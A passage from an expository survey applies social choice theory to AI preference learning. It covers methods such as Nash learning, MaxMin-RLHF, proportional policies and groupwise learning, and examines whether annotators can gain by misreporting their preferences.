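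Collecting feedback from every type of user on every pair does not fully solve the problem for methods that train a policy directly. Shirali and colleagues prove that such a method can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores all pairs on which the types disagree. Using those pairs as well requires separate reward models.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) obtains much stronger results by assuming more about users. It assumes that each user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, as in the shared-space model, and that all users' weight vectors have the same length. It also assumes that researchers can find a pair of responses that differ in any given direction of the feature space.

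One comparison per user is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the average direction that a user chooses matches the direction of that user's weights. Averaging over all users gives the average weights, up to a constant. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the assumptions rule out the populations on which those results depend.

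One comparison per user still cannot show how unequally users benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user reveal the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could choose a response by its average, its spread or another measure. A single graded question also works if users answer only when their preference is strong. Some datasets already collect similar information. MultiPref, for example, distinguishes slight from significant preferences.

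### Best-of-three choices, response times and ratings

Asking users to pick the best of three responses can reveal which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose half of users rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But no one picks B as the best of the three, whereas a third of users would if the six rankings were equally common. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in the family of models it studies, best-of-three choices identify the correlations between utilities and pairwise comparisons do not. Best-of-three choices would still fail to distinguish some populations, such as the two in MoPLEx's four-response example.

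Response times can directly reveal the strength of a preference, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred alternative at a speed v equal to the utility gap. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at b or −b. The chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average time is b × tanh(bv) / v.

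With b = 10, choice sharpness is 20. The 60 users with a gap of 0.1 take 76 units of time on average, and the 40 with a gap of 1 take 10. In the population where everyone slightly prefers A, the average is about 100, so the times distinguish the two populations even though the choices alone could not.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight based on the response time, t. For quick answers, the weight is roughly b/t − 1/b. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap, even with one anonymous choice per user. They can also estimate b from the response times if it is the same for everyone.

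They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between rewards at different times. It performed about as well as a version that knew b in advance, while the method that used only choices stayed biased however much data it had. The method may be harder to apply to AI training, because annotators need time to read long responses and some are more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

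Developers could also ask users to rate each response. If the 60/40 users reported their true utilities, averaging them would give 0.36 and 0.70. But people's ratings are often unstable, as the repeated scores in PRISM showed, and users would need to rate many responses. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) considers rules that use everyone's exact ranking of m alternatives and a few utilities requested from each person. For deterministic rules, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to m with one request per person, √m with two and the cube root of m with three. Gölz and colleagues' bound for Borda does not grow with m, because noisy comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences.

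### Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Averaging utilities requires a common unit, and critics object that people's choices don't provide one. In the model above, choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap. If the 40 users valued B only 0.1 more than A, but their β were ten times as large, they would make the same choices. With A still at 0 for them, A's average utility would be 0.36 and B's 0.34, so A would be the better choice.

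The methods avoid this ambiguity by making assumptions about users. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, Echenique and colleagues give everyone the same decision boundary, and Ge and colleagues make all lists of weights equally long. Averaging ratings assumes that people use the scale in the same way. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the method gives some users more influence than others, and the results don't reveal it.

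Choices also don't reveal the zero point of a person's utility. Adding 1 to each of the 40 users' utilities for both A and B would leave their choices unchanged, and B would still have the higher average. But a rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off user would switch from B to A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem. They favor equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

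*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites another, more general argument for weighted sums, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, so it does not answer the objection about a common unit.

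Refusing to compare different people's utilities brings back Arrow's problem. Echenique and colleagues cite d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who traced Arrow's theorem to the assumption that a person's utilities only rank the options and cannot be compared with anyone else's.

A rough comparison of utility between users is sometimes enough. In the 60/40 example, B has the higher total if each unit of utility for a user in the smaller group is given a weight above 0.15, relative to a unit for a user in the larger group. A majority vote treats everyone's preference as equally strong, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.1.

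## What can be used instead of one ranking for everyone?

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so a developer doesn't have to choose one best response for everyone. Some methods train a single policy that mixes responses or prioritizes the worst-off group. Others give different people different responses.

An example with 60 users who rank A, B, C and 40 who rank C, B, A shows how much the results vary between methods. For methods that need utilities, the example assumes every user values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0.

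### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A lottery gives each alternative a probability. To find a good one, imagine a game in which two players each name an alternative without knowing what the other will name. If they name x and y, the first player scores the margin M(x, y), which is the share of users who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. The second player scores the opposite. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that never loses on average, whatever the other player names:

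Σₓ p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every alternative y.

Such a lottery always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank A, B, C, a third rank B, C, A, and a third rank C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of 1/3. The condition becomes

- against A, p(C) ≥ p(B);
- against B, p(A) ≥ p(C);
- against C, p(B) ≥ p(A).

All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each alternative gets one third.

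In an uneven three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 60% of users prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, the lottery gives A 50%, C 33% and B 17%. If support for A over B grows to 65%, A's probability falls to 43%. An opponent would now gain by naming A against the old probabilities, so C, which beats A, needs a larger share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity as a drawback of maximal lotteries.

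Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which applies the same game to whole policies. It requires only pooled win rates, and the goal is to find the policy whose responses do best against those of its strongest rival. Because there are too many possible responses to list, developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the policy against opponents drawn from its earlier versions. As in RLHF, a penalty usually keeps the policy near the original model.

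The main argument for Nash learning is its guarantee on average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each user makes one comparison. This guarantee holds for any reference model, any limit on how far the policy can move from that model, and any mix of responses in the data. RLHF has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, RLHF chose Y because comparisons with Z dominated the data. Nash learning would compare only policies close to the reference model, which almost never produces Z, so X's 73% win rate over Y would decide the result.

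But the guarantee does not help the 40 users. A lottery that gives B and C a combined probability of q has an expected margin of −0.2 × q against A, so q must be zero. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, everyone gets A. A 51 to 49 split would give the same result.

Nash learning can even be worse than RLHF for a minority. In the earlier example with 55 users who rank A, B, C and 45 who rank B, C, A, RLHF gives the highest reward to B, which everyone ranks first or second. Nash learning chooses A, because a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. If a user's first, second and third choices have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, B's average utility is 0.725 and A's is 0.55.

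### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead judge a policy by the group that it serves worst. Their objective is

max over policies π of [ min over groups h of the average reward rₕ under π ],

with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If nobody has labeled the groups, the method infers them from linked answers:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's choices.
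2. It refits each reward model to its members' choices, then repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, trains the policy on that group's reward for a while, and checks again.

In the 60/40 example, the 60 get an average utility of p(A) + 0.5 × p(B), and the 40 get p(C) + 0.5 × p(B). The lower of these two averages reaches its maximum, 0.5, whenever A and C are equally likely. The policy could therefore always give B, alternate between A and C, or mix these two options. If both groups valued B at slightly more than 0.5, it would always give B.

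This calculation does not account for group sizes, so the result would be the same with 99 users in one group and one in the other. Many people would consider that unfair to the 99. The objective also depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which cannot be inferred from comparisons.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. The two groups' preferences were compatible, unlike those of the 60 and the 40.

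A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and users simulated by GPT-4. The clustering step sorted all users correctly by its fourth round. In one pair of groups, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary RLHF on equal amounts of data from both groups reached 56% and 52%. With ten times as many users from the first group, it reached 55% and 45%, so the second group was worse off than with the original model. In the two other pairs, MaxMin beat RLHF on balanced data by 1 to 3 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

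A small group supplies few comparisons, which makes its reward model unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by learning a common set of traits from everyone's comparisons, then learning only the weights on those traits separately for each group. If the groups share some values, the majority's comparisons help estimate the minority's rewards. The method assumes that the groups are known, although MaxMin's clustering step could identify them.

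The researchers tested GPT-2 on film reviews and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems. In the math test, most simulated users wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how well each policy satisfied the minority:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
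|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. Sharing traits between groups helped most when the minority was tiny. On math, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the shared traits were too restrictive for a group with enough data of its own. MaxMin's math score fell when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

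### Responses in proportion to their supporters

Another option is to give each response roughly in proportion to the share of users who like it best. The simplest way is to pick a user at random and give that user's favorite, which would produce A 60% of the time and C 40%. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. It requires knowing each user's favorite, which can't be determined from pooled win rates.

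Kim and colleagues work out what win rates do reveal. Anyone who ranks A first prefers A in every comparison, so the share of users who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Their method takes this upper limit, u, for each alternative and sets

π(A) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B) + u(C)).

In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The policy gives A 43% of the time, and B and C 29% each. B's share is surprisingly high for a response that nobody ranks first, but the win rates are the same as in the spread-out population described earlier, where a third of users rank the responses A, B, C and the rest are divided evenly among the other five rankings. In that population, 47% rank A first and 27% each rank B and C first, which is close to the policy's shares.

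The policy guarantees every alternative at least its supporters' share divided by the sum of the limits. Here the sum is 1.4, so A and C each get at least 71% of their supporters' share. Developers can calculate this percentage from the data before using the policy, but it can be very low. Kim and colleagues prove that with m alternatives, no method based on win rates can guarantee more than 2/m of the supporters' share for every population.

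A proportional policy also conflicts with majority rule. Condorcet consistency would require giving A every time, so supporters of C would never get C. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point in between by multiplying each u by e^(t × u) before calculating the probabilities. At t = 0 the policy is proportional, and as t grows it concentrates on the alternative with the highest limit. In the example, raising t from 0 to 10 increases A's probability from 43% to 85%.

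They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share, and people preferred its picks to a random film 60% of the time. RLHF and Nash learning raised that figure to 78% and 77%, but gave some films with supporters no chance of being picked.

The results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, were weaker. When the researchers trained it on simulated votes about ten colors, even the most proportional setting gave one color only 9% of its supporters' share. In two tests with preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, the lowest figures were 14% for level of expertise and 50% for writing style, compared with 13% and 38% for direct preference optimization, which is not designed for proportionality. Kim and colleagues regard these tests as initial evidence and say measuring proportionality in language models is still an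 open problem.

The method considers only first choices and shares out the chance of a good response. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives the 60 an average of 0.57 and the 40 an average of 0.43. Giving everyone A would result in averages of 1 and 0. Compared with that, the method helps the minority a great deal but lowers the average over all users from 0.60 to 0.51.

### A small set of reward models

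A developer can also keep several reward models instead of averaging everyone's preferences into one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted set of them. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The data must include several annotators' votes on each comparison, but need not show who cast them.

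For the 60/40 example, two reward models are enough to reproduce the votes. One ranks A, B, C with a weight of 60%, and the other ranks C, B, A with a weight of 40%. Other sets match the votes equally well. A set with weights of 20% on A, B, C; 40% on B, A, C; and 40% on C, A, B also gives win rates of 60% on all three pairs. If the developer then trains a policy on each reward model and picks one at random for each conversation, according to the weights, users get A 60% of the time with the first set but only 20% with the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and aim only to reproduce the votes, not to identify the real groups behind them.

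Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but small, approximately calibrated sets always exist. A set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε, however many annotators there are. Models that represent extreme views can also be removed with a limited loss of accuracy.

The method builds the set one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the annotators' vote shares. Each later model learns to predict the remaining error, and the method readjusts all the weights after adding it.

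The researchers tested sets of up to eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models often matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one winner could. On a 60 to 40 split, a model that picks one winner has a squared error of at least 0.4² = 0.16. This is a fairly easy standard to beat, because a single ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model could predict the 60% share. Unlike that single model, a set provides several coherent rankings, each of which can train its own policy. The models ranked responses differently, but the researchers did not train policies on them or ask users to judge the results.

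The system can use the set in three ways. It can show responses from all the policies or merge those responses into one answer, let users choose the policy that suits them, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. If the set matches the two camps, showing both responses would let all 100 users find their favorite.

### Different responses for different groups

Many AI services know something about a user from account settings, custom instructions or saved conversations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information to give different groups different lotteries. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. Overlap makes this harder, since a person may be young, a parent and a coffee expert. Twenty groups can produce more than a million combinations, most of them with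 too few members to learn from.

Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), needs one comparison per user and a list of the groups to which that user belongs:

1. Every group starts with the same lottery and the same weight.
2. When a user arrives, the method mixes the lotteries of that user's groups according to their current weights and learning rates.
3. The user compares two responses. The method shifts the lotteries of all that user's groups towards the winner. It raises the weight of any group whose lottery favored the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did.
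4. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

With enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of users sampled from the group and grows only slowly with the number of groups. If a group's members all share a favorite and the limit on moving away from the reference model allows it, their distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss.

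This is a stronger guarantee than protecting the worst-off group. Brodkey and colleagues compare GLHF with Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that reduces the largest training loss among the groups. Under that method, a group with a smaller loss may still be far from its best possible result.

The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They defined six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, expertise and working from home. They then measured each policy's distortion for the group it served worst:

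| Method | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every alternative | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, picking at random served the worst-served group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised the average by favoring popular coffees, which left groups with other tastes worse off. GLHF's advantage over random choice was much smaller than its advantage over Nash learning.

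For the second column, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Random choice did badly in this test partly because two of the six answers were wrong. In both tests, the researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the gains may be smaller for the groups a company already has in its records.

Group labels help only if preferences differ between the groups. If the 60 and the 40 are labeled as separate groups, GLHF learns to give A to the 60 and C to the 40, and everyone gets their first choice. If the only labels are age groups, and each age group is also split 60 to 40, everyone gets A again.

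### A reward model for each person

Personalization goes further and models each user with their own reward function. Few users make enough comparisons to train a separate model. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, personalization methods therefore use the shared-space model and estimate each person's position from a handful of choices. In one common form, the dimensions are component rewards learned from the pooled data, and users differ only in the weight they give to each component. SharedRep-RLHF uses the same structure for groups rather than individual users. Other methods describe each user by a short list of numbers that the model receives along with the prompt, or add a small set of personal parameters to a shared model.

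In the 60/40 example, one component is enough, so the method only has to work out which group a user belongs to. Suppose people choose in line with their own ranking 90% of the time. If a new user picks C over A, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 40% to 86%, and if they then pick C over B, it rises to 98%. Before the first choice, the best guess is that the user prefers A, so new users from the minority start out getting the response they like least.

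Real tastes vary in more ways than this, and each additional component takes more answers to estimate. GLHF's guarantee does not depend on any such shared structure, but it covers groups rather than individuals. The survey also cites calls to limit even accurate personalization because it may reinforce people's existing views.

### When everyone must share one decision

The table shows what each method would do in the 60/40 example, without a penalty for moving away from the original model:

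| Method | The 60 get | The 40 get | Information needed | Can make one shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | A | A | Anonymous comparisons | Yes |
| Nash learning | A | A | Anonymous comparisons | Yes |
| MaxMin and SharedRep | B, or A and C equally often | The same as the 60 | Group labels, or several answers per user | Yes |
| Proportional policy | A 43%, B 29%, C 29% | The same as the 60 | Anonymous comparisons | Only by a random draw |
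| Calibrated set, picked at random | A 60%, C 40%, if the set matches the camps | The same as the 60 | Several annotators per comparison | Only by a random draw or a merged answer |
| GLHF | A | C | Group labels | No |
| Personal reward models | A | C | Several answers per user | No |

The two methods that give everyone their first choice work only if people can receive different responses. They can't help a committee that wants an AI system to draft one public statement, or a company that must set one rule for requests that affect other people.

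A random draw is more appealing when a decision comes up repeatedly. Over 100 conversations, a user among the 40 would get C about 29 times under the proportional policy. For a single decision, the same policy gives the 40 a 43% chance of getting their last choice and the 60 a 29% chance of getting theirs. Always choosing B would give neither group its last choice. Among these methods, only MaxMin and SharedRep are designed directly to find such a compromise, and they choose B with certainty only if both groups value it more than half as much as their first choice.

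Language models can write new responses, so the choice need not be limited to A, B and C. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes systems that write new statements for a divided group, including the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps people find a shared position. A fourth response that both camps rank above B would be better for this purpose than anything the methods in the table could select from A, B and C.

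## Can users gain by misreporting their preferences?

The methods above take users' answers at face value, so someone who knows how a method combines answers can sometimes get a better result by giving false ones. Borda knew this about his own rule and replied to critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men," as Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) recount in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation*. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences tried the rule and dropped it for this reason.

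### The misreporting game

Suppose again that 60 users rank A, B, C and 40 rank C, B, A, and that only the winner matters. If everyone is honest, A wins under Borda. If the 40 report B, C, A instead, B wins with 140 points to A's 120. The 40 prefer B to A, so they gain by misreporting.

The 60 can respond by reporting A, C, B. This takes 60 points away from B, and A wins again. But those points now go to C, so C wins if the 40 go back to reporting truthfully. The 60 then do best by reporting truthfully too, and everyone is back at the start.

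| | The 40 report C, B, A (honest) | The 40 report B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| **The 60 report A, B, C (honest)** | A wins: A 120, B 100, C 80 | B wins: B 140, A 120, C 40 |
| **The 60 report A, C, B** | C wins: C 140, A 120, B 40 | A wins: A 120, C 100, B 80 |

In every cell, one of the groups would do better by switching its report, so no pair of these reports is stable. The groups can reach a stable outcome only by randomizing their reports. Suppose a user gets a utility of 1 if their first choice wins, 0.5 if their second choice wins and 0 if their last choice wins. Then neither group can raise its average utility by changing its strategy when the 60 report honestly two thirds of the time and the 40 one third of the time. A and B each win with probability 4/9, and C wins with probability 1/9. The 40 get an average utility of 1/3, compared with 0 when everyone is honest.

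The 60 have a safer option if they can split into two groups. If 30 of them report A, B, C and the other 30 report A, C, B, neither B nor C can get more than 110 points, so A wins whatever the 40 do. Half of the majority then has to misreport its preferences to get the same result as if everyone had reported honestly.

The 40 need to coordinate too. Each of them who switches adds only one point to B, so at least 21 must switch. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) studies this kind of case, in which only people with the same preferences may misreport. Here the attempt carries no risk as long as the 60 stay honest, because A still wins if too few people join in.

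Misreporting doesn't always make users as a whole worse off. A's average utility is 0.6, so if both groups value B at more than 0.6, the lie that elects B raises the average. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes simulations in which strategic voting under Borda elected the candidate with the highest total utility more often than honest voting did, but elected the Condorcet winner less often.

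### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no user can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other users report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule is strategyproof if it meets all of these conditions:

- It picks a single winner without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win.
- Users may submit any ranking.
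- No user is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

When a condition is dropped, a rule can be strategyproof, meaning that no user can gain by misreporting. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof because voting for the one you like less can only help that one win. If preferences fit Duncan Black's pattern, with the alternatives along a line, choosing the median user's favorite is also strategyproof. In the example, that favorite is A. The 40 users are all on the far side of the median, so they cannot change this outcome, whatever they report.

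The theorem shows that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but not how often such situations arise or whether a user could recognize one. In this example, the 40 cannot gain by lying under Copeland, because A beats both rivals by at least 60 to 40 whatever they report.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares voting rules by the number of extra honest copies of a user's vote that would always do at least as well as that user's best lie. Under Borda with m alternatives, the number is m − 2. No rule that treats all voters equally and lets every alternative win can guarantee a lower number for electorates of every size. Under rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, the number is at least about half the electorate. With 10 alternatives and 1,001 voters, it is 8 for Borda and at least 500 for these rules.

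The example has three alternatives, so one honest recruit should help the group at least as much as one liar. B wins if 21 of the 40 lie, but if all 40 stay honest and recruit 21 people who agree with them, C wins with 122 points to B's 121 and A's 120. This limit on the value of lying is less reassuring for language models, which can produce an enormous number of alternative responses.

### From votes to rewards

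Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have the same reasons to misreport as Borda voters, because fitted rewards follow Borda scores. With pairwise comparisons, each of the 40 has to give only one false answer, choosing B over C. This raises B's average win rate from 50% to 70%, above A's 60%, so B gets the highest reward. The false answers also look like unanimous agreement, because all 100 users now choose B over C.

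Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion because in their analysis, the model chooses between two responses with the probability that the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts, instead of always giving the response with the highest reward. They prove that standard RLHF is then strategyproof if annotators' choices contain no noise and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

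Suppose the model faces the three pairs in the example equally often. If everyone reports honestly, it picks A 40% of the time, B 33% and C 27%. If the 40 lie about B and C, it picks A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. The lie only shifts picks from C, their first choice, to B, their second, so their average utility falls from 0.43 to 0.37. The lie benefits them when training pushes the policy strongly towards the highest reward, as RLHF does when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak.

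Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators whose choices follow the standard model of noisy choice also gain by exaggerating, which means picking their preferred response more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

When users exaggerate, their choices can stop showing how strong their preferences are. In the earlier example, where 60 users slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, honest answers at a choice sharpness of 1 give A a win rate of 42%, so B wins. If the 60 always pick A, its win rate rises to 71%. If the 40 also always pick B, A still wins with 60%, and average utility is 0.36 instead of 0.70. This exaggeration would be very hard to detect because nobody has chosen a response they like less.

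### Taking the median

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. One of its proofs uses two annotators and two responses. Suppose the first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response X scores 0.5 on both features, while Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The annotators' utilities add up to 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so X wins.

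If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under a method that maximizes total utility, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, eliminate almost all achievable welfare. MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof either.

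Their alternative is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. It puts a margin of error around each set of weights.
3. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights.
4. It picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians the margins allow.

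An annotator whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The guarantee also requires that a policy can adjust every feature independently. If it can, and the weights are known exactly, the method turns each feature up or down depending on the sign of its median weight. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so nobody gains by voting against their own preference. Real responses may not allow independent adjustment. For example, adding detail usually adds length.

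The method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate the weights. With high probability, an annotator can gain at most an amount roughly proportional to

κ × √(d / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit.

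The method also costs some welfare. With k annotators, its shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

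The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more annotators join, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. Suppose a single feature distinguishes A from B, with a weight of 0.1 for 60% of annotators and −1 for the other 40%. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, so the method picks A no matter how many annotators take part, even though B has the higher average utility.

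Without assumptions about which policies are possible, the welfare loss is much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof RLHF method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, each annotator might have a favorite response that is worthless to everyone else, while all of them like one shared response almost as much as their favorite. A rule that follows a single annotator then produces about 1/k of the welfare that the shared response would.

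### Random dictatorship

Another way around the theorem is to choose by lottery. Random dictatorship, which picks a randomly drawn user's favorite, is strategyproof if the odds of the draw are fixed in advance. A user's report matters only if that user is drawn, and an honest report then gets them their first choice. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if at least three alternatives are possible and preferences are unrestricted, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lotteries that always pick an alternative when every user ranks it first.

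Its weakness in the 60/40 example is that B never wins, even if both groups like it almost as much as their first choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more rules become strategyproof when every user's utility is a weighted sum of features. They summarize a model by its impact, a list of numbers that measure how strongly its choices favor each feature across the questions it will face. Multiplying a user's weights by the matching numbers and adding the results gives that user's welfare. Choosing a model then becomes a linear social choice problem, in which a rule selects one list of numbers for everyone.

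Voting by issues is a family of strategyproof rules. Users vote on each question separately, and an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. Exaggerating a preference doesn't help, because only its direction counts. Random dictatorship is the special case in which each response's probability equals its share of the votes. A single model with the right amount of randomness can give every user the same expected welfare as drawing a user for each conversation, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

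The researchers used people's real choices to estimate how much welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the policy that has the highest total utility. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for AI responses in the Community Alignment dataset, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. It was larger where majorities were narrower. In theory the loss has no upper limit, because a few people may care intensely about something on which most others have a weak opposite preference. But the comparison assumes that the developer knows everyone's true preferences. If people would misreport them under the policy meant to maximize utility, the real loss from random dictatorship is smaller.

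### Who is likely to misreport?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators, users and red-teamers (people who try to provoke bad behavior from a model) as voters who may want to steer the model. Their motives and opportunities differ considerably.

Paid annotators usually have little to gain from misreporting their preferences. They may never use the finished model, they rarely know how others are answering, and each supplies a small part of the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. The evidence is strongest for careless or unstable answers, like the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Inconsistency doesn't suggest a strategy, since someone trying to steer a model would probably answer consistently. The strategic annotators in Kleine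 Buening and colleagues' work are hypothetical.

However, payment can create a motive to misreport. The survey describes output-agreement schemes, which reward people whose answers match. If one of the 40 compares A with C and earns a bonus for matching another randomly chosen annotator, an honest answer will match 39% of the time and a false one 61%. Reliability methods that give dissenters' answers less weight, or even count them in reverse, create a similar reason to pretend to agree if pay or influence depends on the reliability score. Under another scheme, Bayesian truth serum, people also predict how others will answer, and they earn rewards for answers that prove more common than predicted. This is meant to reward honest answers from people in the minority too.

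Users adjust their behavior when they expect to benefit. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

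These people were trying to improve their own recommendations, not to outvote anyone, so the closest parallel in AI is a personalized model, where a user's feedback directly affects the answers that user receives. In a reward model shared by millions, one person's feedback makes almost no difference. Developers also know less about users than about contracted annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using performance gaps between models to weight each user's comparisons.

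Organized groups have a stronger motive to misreport and enough votes to affect the result. Davies and colleagues tested how easily a coalition that knows everyone else's votes can manipulate a Borda election. In 99% of more than 60,000 randomly generated elections, their algorithms quickly found the smallest coalition that could succeed and how it should vote. They also cite evidence of strategic voting when Kiribati used a variant of Borda to choose presidential candidates in 1991.

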